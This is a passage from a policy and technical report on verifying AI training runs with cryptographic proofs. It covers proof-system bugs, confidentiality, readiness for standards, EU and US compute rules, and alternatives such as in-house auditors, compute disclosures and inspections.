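A proof system can be mathematically sound and still accept false claims because of a programming mistake. The most common mistake is a missing constraint. In the earlier rounding example, the trainer writes 257 = 2 · 128 + 1, and the constraints check that the remainder is 0 or 1. If the programmer forgets that check, a trainer can write 257 = 2 · 100 + 57 and pass off 200 as the rounded result. Proofs from honest trainers still pass, so testing with honest runs never reveals the problem.

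Such mistakes have occurred in software that protects large sums of money. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that stayed hidden for years and could have let someone counterfeit coins, and an attack on another system, Aztec Connect, that took about $2.1 million. They also tried six automatic bug-finding tools on 70 real flaws in hand-written constraints. When they isolated the faulty code, the tools together found 32 of the flaws. In complete projects, the tools found only 11 of the 56 flaws whose projects could still be compiled. No tool found any of the six flaws in a circuit's overall design.

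A zkVM also relies on a compiler, which translates the checking program into machine instructions. If the compiler makes a mistake, the proof is about a different program from the one the auditor approved. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this risk. *Arguzz* (2025) tests zkVMs by generating programs whose correct output is known, running them, and injecting faults to imitate a dishonest prover. A conformance test for training proofs could do the same with training steps.

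Another weakness is how proof software obtains its random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir method computes the auditor's random questions from a hash of the trainer's previous messages, so that no auditor has to send them. In 2025, the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke this method for a widely studied type of proof. Their attack, which works for any hash function, used a program that computes the hash function itself and can therefore predict the questions. This let them make valid-looking proofs of false results.

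The attacker has to choose the program, so the obvious defence is to have the auditor choose it instead. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the checking program is public and the trainer supplies only a specification. It also uses a different type of proof, to which the attack doesn't automatically apply. Even so, a standard should limit specifications to a fixed list of operations, so that a trainer can't embed its own program in one. Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who named Fiat–Shamir errors among the major gaps in today's bug-finding tools.

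### Can a computer check the checker?

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs. Someone writes a precise statement about a program and a proof of it in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. The trainer's software doesn't have to be correct for the auditor to be safe, so there is less to verify. Kolozyan and colleagues explain that soundness depends on the constraints, the mathematics of the proof system and the auditor's program. A mistake in the trainer's software can make an honest proof fail, but it can't make a false one pass.

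So far, most of this work covers the constraints of single components. The proofs for OpenVM, a zkVM, assume that the mechanism linking its components is sound. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) proves properties of a written algorithm and leaves the software that implements it to future work. The training design's floating-point constraints don't exist as working software yet, so nobody can have verified them.

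AI can help write the proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* used two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, and Lean checked everything they produced. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the company Succinct had Anthropic's model formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptography. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for peer review.

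For an auditor's program, the guarantee to prove is that if it accepts a proof, the selected steps followed the committed specification, except with a stated probability. Someone still has to write that statement correctly, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, which would be worthless.

Such a guarantee now looks feasible for the auditor's program and the constraints for a small set of operations. Some parts need no proof because a computer can try every case. For example, a developer can compare every entry in a 16-bit activation function's table with the chip's output. The goal should be one theorem that lists every assumption and covers the whole path from an accepted proof to the training step, with an automatic recheck whenever the code changes.

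### Confidentiality as something to test

Trainers will want to know exactly what an audit reveals. The security analysis by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treats the following as public: the number of layers, the approximate scale, the training settings and schedule, the length of the run, the Merkle roots, the network fingerprints, the proof sizes, the positions of the checks and the verdict. Many developers would regard the schedule as a trade secret.

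Commitments can also leak information. Opening document C in the earlier Merkle tree reveals the fingerprint of document D. An auditor could use that fingerprint to test guesses about D, so each document needs its own secret random number. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the neighbouring fingerprints, but Allen and colleagues describe how loosely the term "zero-knowledge" is used, so a standard should require evidence of hiding. Dalal reports that Succinct's VEIL software adds hiding to one family of proofs with about 3 percent more proving work.

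Repeated audits can reveal a secret that no single audit would. Suppose an auditor may ask whether the share of medical text in a dataset is below any chosen limit and gets an exact answer. The auditor can find the share to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten questions by starting at 50 percent and halving the remaining range each time. A standard could fix the questions before the run or limit their number. Simultaneous audits, such as two regulators questioning the same run, need separate analysis because the privacy argument of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers only proofs made one after another.

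Each secret in the system also needs an agreed holder:

| Secret | Holder | What could happen if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's seed, until the record is final | Auditor | The trainer could cheat only in steps that nobody will check |
| Random numbers added to the data | Trainer | Outsiders could test guesses about the data |
| The key for fingerprints of network traffic | Network anchor and trainer | The auditor could test guesses about the traffic |
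| The key with which the network anchor signs | Network anchor | Someone could forge a traffic record |

The third row is awkward because, in the safer version of the design, the auditor owns the tap but must not know the key inside it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open what happens if someone breaks into the tap, if the trainer colludes with whoever controls it, or if the key has to be replaced during a run.

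A laboratory can test confidentiality with a guessing game. It prepares two training runs that use different data but match in everything the trainer has agreed to disclose. It picks one by coin toss and gives the testers the complete audit record of that run. The testers, who know both datasets, try to identify the run. If they were purely guessing, they would usually be right between 469 and 531 times in 1,000 rounds. A much higher score means that information is leaking, perhaps through the size of a proof, the time between steps or an error message. A score within that range doesn't prove that nothing leaks, because more skilled testers might do better. The mathematical argument for confidentiality is therefore still necessary.

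### How ready is the technology for a standard?

Engineers often rate a technology's readiness on a nine-point scale, from a basic principle at level 1 to a system proven in use at level 9. Ansari condenses the scale into four grades and places cryptographic proof of training in the second lowest, "requires R&D", which covers levels 2 and 3. Physical inspection of data centres is in the highest grade, which covers levels 7 to 9. Where published assessments disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one.

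A single grade covers work at very different stages of development. Ansari defines "requires R&D" as lacking working prototypes, but several prototypes have proved training steps for small networks, which would usually count as level 4, a demonstration in the laboratory. A proof of a frontier run in the chips' own arithmetic is closer to level 2, because the design exists only on paper. The scale also doesn't measure reliability, so a regulator would need the false-alarm and detection rates as well as the level.

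The standards bodies have not yet covered proofs of training. The American standards agency, NIST, follows zero-knowledge proofs "toward future useful standards". Its current call for cryptographic schemes invites proofs that someone knows a secret, such as the private key that belongs to a public one, and received preliminary submissions in 2026. ZKProof, an open initiative of companies and academics, works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs in general, emphasizing security and compatibility between systems, as Maller (2023) explains in *Standards for Zero-Knowledge Proofs and their Relevance to the NIST Threshold Call*. ISO (2026) has published guidelines, ISO/IEC 27565, on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect privacy. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as risk management and record-keeping, but the threshold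 of 10²⁵ operations belongs to the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

It may be wise to wait before setting a standard. Peralta (2024), in *NIST's views on standardisation of advanced cryptography*, warns that companies invest heavily in complying with a standard, which makes a premature one hard to withdraw. But NIST (2023) argues that a public process can produce useful reference material before a field is ready for standards. For proofs of training, a good start would be a small public model with its complete specification, the correct hashes for every step, and a collection of altered runs that any checking program must reject.

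## Which gaps matter most to regulators, and which to developers?

None of the main AI laws requires a proof of training, and most of their requirements concern things such a proof can't show. The main exception is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. To enforce it, a regulator mostly needs a full account of a company's chips. A court hearing a dispute about training data needs to detect far smaller violations, and states that distrust each other need to find hidden clusters. Developers have the most to lose from a false accusation.

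### What the European rules ask for

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The trainer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks. Article 52 requires the trainer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The notice must include information showing that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so.

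Trainers above the threshold therefore have to show that they are above it. Trainers below it don't routinely have to show anything, so a proof that a run stayed under 10²⁵ operations would be useful mainly when the Commission suspects that a trainer that reported nothing is above the threshold.

The legal total covers more than the final training run. If a trainer generates 100 texts and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the texts are public. It must also count the earlier training of any weights that the model starts from. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover either item, so its running total could fall short of the legal one. But a trainer doesn't have to count the training of a reward model, or the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. A converter that leaves out such recalculation would still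 give the right total under the European rule.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A trainer who honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may really have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by the time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent, this gives

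10,000 × 2.6 million seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Ansari points out that cloud companies' billing records already contain the type of chip and the hours of use. A regulator could leave out the last factor and get an upper limit, here 2.6 × 10²⁵. If a company's bills for all its chips allow for at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations, nobody needs a cryptographic proof that it stayed below the threshold. The method is weaker for companies that own their data centres, because no outside supplier keeps the records. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

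The Commission has strong legal powers, including the power under Article 92 to evaluate models directly. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can do so when a company's written answers are insufficient or the Commission's scientific advisers raise an alert. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and everything the company's employees can see. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do.

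A European regulator doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof to see information protected as trade secrets. The secrecy such a proof provides benefits the developer more than the regulator. But the regulator can't tell from a finished model how much computation went into it, and can examine past training only if the developer has kept honest records.

### What the American rules ask for

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check their claims. As passed in 2025, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days.

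The law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as a first for an American state. At the federal level, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

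| Duty | Could a training proof help? |
|---|---|
| Notify the EU of a model above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, with the total for each declared run |
| Summarise the training data and have a copyright policy (EU) | Partly; a proof can tie the summary to the committed data but can't show that the labels are right |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (California, New York) | Only for promises about training, such as leaving out certain data |
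| Undergo an independent audit (Illinois) | As evidence for the auditor |
| Assess and reduce risks | No |
| Report incidents | No, though investigators could use a committed training record to look for the cause |

Risk assessments deal with what a model can do and how people might misuse it, and incidents usually happen after training.

### What each user needs most

Each ranking below follows from the mistake that would cost that user the most.

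| User | First | Second | Third | Least urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator checking compute | A full account of the company's chips | Reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models | An independent check of the operation count | Exact rounding |
| Regulator or court checking data | Catching a few bad steps | The origin of starting weights and generated texts | Commitments that date from the run | Traffic inside machines |
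| Parties to an international agreement | Undeclared clusters | Work hidden on declared chips | Equipment that both sides trust | The price of proofs |
| Developer | False accusations | Support for its training methods without much slowdown | Secrecy and delay | Undeclared clusters |

**A regulator checking compute** with a legal margin of 30 percent has little need for a proof that reproduces the chips' rounding, because a version of the run in whole-number arithmetic uses nearly the same number of operations. Computation that the proof leaves out matters more. If reinforcement learning takes 28 percent of the operations, the true total is 39 percent higher than a reported total that covers only pre-training, which is outside the margin. A full account of the company's chips would also help catch swapped weights, since the company must have trained the other model somewhere.

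**When a court is deciding a data claim**, by contrast, a few bad steps can settle the case, and reliably catching five among 100,000 steps would cost about $840 million at the published prices. But the court already has the disputed model. If the trainer could prove every step from randomly generated starting weights to that exact model, it wouldn't matter which chips did the work, so the court wouldn't need recordings of network traffic.

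Courts usually get involved years after training, and no later proof can replace a commitment that the developer never made. Missing commitments are also the easiest gap to close, because developers could start publishing Merkle roots of their datasets now, before anyone can prove the training itself.

**Parties to an international agreement** may face a state whose intelligence services help it cheat, so they worry first about a forbidden training run at an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six largely independent approaches. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each approach independently missed half of violations, all six together would miss one in 64. But at a secret site with older chips and no monitoring devices, only the three that rely on people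 would work, and together they would miss one in eight.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, also treat different approaches as complementary in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They sort the options into human oversight, proofs, and monitoring of infrastructure. They stress that the two countries would need verification research that both trust, because a device developed by only one side is unlikely to reassure the other.

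For a developer, an audit that wrongly fails honest runs would be worse than no audit, and silent hardware errors make such failures a real risk. The highest measured slowdown, 8.2 percent, would add about a week to a 90-day run. Proofs could also delay a release. If proving began only after the run, 1,000 full checks would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 290 days, or all 16,384 GPUs of a large cluster for about 18 days. Making proofs during the run would avoid most of the wait but require extra chips.

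### Where these needs conflict

Developers and regulators disagree most sharply over hardware errors. A developer wants the auditor to excuse unexplained mismatches, while a state checking a rival has to assume that some of them are deliberate. Measuring real hardware faults would narrow the dispute, but someone would still have to decide whether it is worse to accuse an honest developer or to miss a dishonest one.

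Developers would also like to keep the training specification secret and reveal only its hash, but the hash would hide a wrong operation count or disguised reinforcement learning. A domestic regulator can demand to see the specification, while two rival states would need a machine or group of people they both trust to read it for them.

The users would also spend a research budget differently. Proofs that take less computation would mainly help courts, and better recordings of network traffic would mainly help treaty inspectors. A domestic regulator might get more from proofs for reinforcement learning, since checking only a compute limit already takes comparatively little computation. All of them would benefit from commitments and repeatable training, so these two are the best place to start.

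### What is available sooner

**Auditors inside the company** can start at once. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what Anthropic employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the American nuclear regulator as a precedent because it has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear plant in the country since 1978.

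Such auditors can read a risk assessment, ask who approved a training run and notice that the company has not reported an incident, none of which a training proof does. They can also replay part of the run, which is much cheaper than proving it. Replaying 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run takes about 1 percent of the original computation, or roughly $1 million for a $100 million run, while the same number of zero-knowledge checks would cost $14 million. Replay also covers the whole batch, which those checks do not.

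As with any replay, the company has to trust the auditors with its secrets. Six auditors also can't tell by looking at a log whether it matches what thousands of chips did, so they need early commitments and control over the replay machines. The advantage of cryptographic proof is clearest between rival states and much weaker between a company and its own regulator.

**Verified compute allocation disclosures** are regular reports, checked by an outside auditor, on what a company uses its chips for. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development depends on them, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A training proof covers only one declared run, so it can't rule out such work.

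*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a process in which the company logs every job with its GPU-hours, the person or program that started it, and the code or model involved. The company then sorts the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and "capabilities" research, which makes models more powerful. It could publish each category's share of compute every two weeks, with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. The auditor checks the result.

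Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a company's total computing, the error for a company running 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed would be about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, enough for seven training runs above the European threshold.

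The categories also require judgement, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. This imprecision may be acceptable for a cap on research. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. With an error of six percentage points, the true share could be 21 percent, still far below the 64 percent in their example of current use. Disclosures are therefore better for checking how a company divides its computing, and training proofs for checking what happened in a particular run.

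Trusted hardware would be faster and cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trust in the chip's maker and has been attacked successfully before. Ansari lists a series of such attacks on SGX, Intel's earlier technology for protected computing.

**Inspection** is the most mature of the four and can help with undeclared sites, which training proofs can't. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right, so a legal right to inspect may not be enough. Whistleblowers can tell inspectors where to go, and the American financial regulator's reward programme has paid them more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. But an inspector who finds a room full of GPUs still needs records, replay or proofs to find out what they are computing.

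### Should verification of inference come first?

A monitored data centre could also limit itself to inference, which means running finished models to answer questions. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as showing that monitored chips only run permitted models. This could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would let some training continue by checking that it stays within agreed limits. *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, proposes verifying inference first and training later.

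The reasons for this order are mostly technical. An auditor who has an approved model can recompute one of its answers from a short text, while checking a training step requires the weights, the optimiser state and a whole batch. An inference-only site could also operate within the bandwidth limits described earlier. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack could send more than two million tokens of text every second, but it would need 28 hours to send one gradient for a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each.

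*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes other simple measures, such as wiping the machines' memory every few minutes so that nobody can copy out a new checkpoint in time. It estimates that finding ways around such limits would take at least a year, giving governments time to develop better verification, unless AI speeds up the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over a large share of AI research within several years, so the delay could be shorter. Ansari also reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, using methods that rarely exchange data.

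Lui accepts that work on inference is useful and doesn't recommend going straight for training verification, but she objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference. A pause may also be harder to agree on than a limit. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, adds in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them reopen.

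Reinforcement learning makes the division between inference and training less clear. Generating millions of answers on monitored chips would count as inference, but a developer could then use those answers to train a model on hidden chips. An inference-only agreement must therefore control where the answers go.

Deploying inference verification first makes sense because it will probably be ready first, but postponing research on training verification is much harder to justify. Training proofs need years of development. If that work started only after inference verification was in use, governments would spend years after a pause began with no way to allow limited training. The two approaches also share components, including repeatable software, commitments and network recorders, so early work on these components would be useful whichever approach governments choose.

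Political interest in such tools is growing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The paper suggests that domestic regulation might come before international agreements. In that case, auditors and compute disclosures would probably be in use well before zero-knowledge proofs.

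### Is three years realistic?

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. That would be around mid-2029, more than a year after the first audits in Illinois could begin. Estimates for new verification hardware range from five and a half to ten years.

These figures are compatible because a proof of concept needs one cooperative cluster, while the hardware estimates include manufacturing the chips and installing them widely. The three-year plan also relies on existing GPUs and on taps that engineers can build from parts already on sale.

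Deploying verification within three years seems possible but optimistic for pre-training a dense model on one cluster. Exact proofs of the backward pass, a suitable tap and measurements of silent errors are still missing, though teams can work on them at the same time.

Regulators should not plan on using the system in 2029, because a proof of concept would still need a standard, tests for false accusations, and support for reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models. Routine use before the early 2030s seems unlikely. Treaty negotiators have reason to hurry, because Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may end before the controls are ready.

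### Will compute thresholds still be worth checking?

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. In December 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Some of Anthropic's models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model.

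Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take

10²⁵ / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²² operations

in three years, when the first full training proofs might arrive. A thousand H100s at 40 percent of top speed could do that in about a day and a half. A threshold that never changed would miss such a model, and a perfect proof of compliance would tell the regulator very little about the danger.

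Limiting large training runs doesn't stop algorithms from improving either. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had worked out around half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. But some techniques show their benefit only at large scale, so researchers still need big clusters to test them. Ansari mentions two other ways around a threshold, which are transferring abilities from a larger model and letting a finished model use more computation on each answer.

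The Commission can change the European threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶, which would keep the rules focused on the largest runs. But rising efficiency is a reason to lower it, so that it still covers models of the same ability. Lowering it would bring in many more trainers and much smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

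Compute limits are probably still useful as a first filter. The best algorithms also make the largest runs more productive, and Anthropic calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A regulator can use training compute to decide which developers to examine, then test what their models can do. For choosing developers, a rough total for all of a company's chips is more useful than an exact total for one run.

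The limit in a proof is easy to change because it is only a number that the trainer commits to before the run. Checking that number may become less useful, but the same commitments and step proofs can also support claims about training data and methods, which will matter at any scale. Research funders should give those claims at least as much weight as operation counts.
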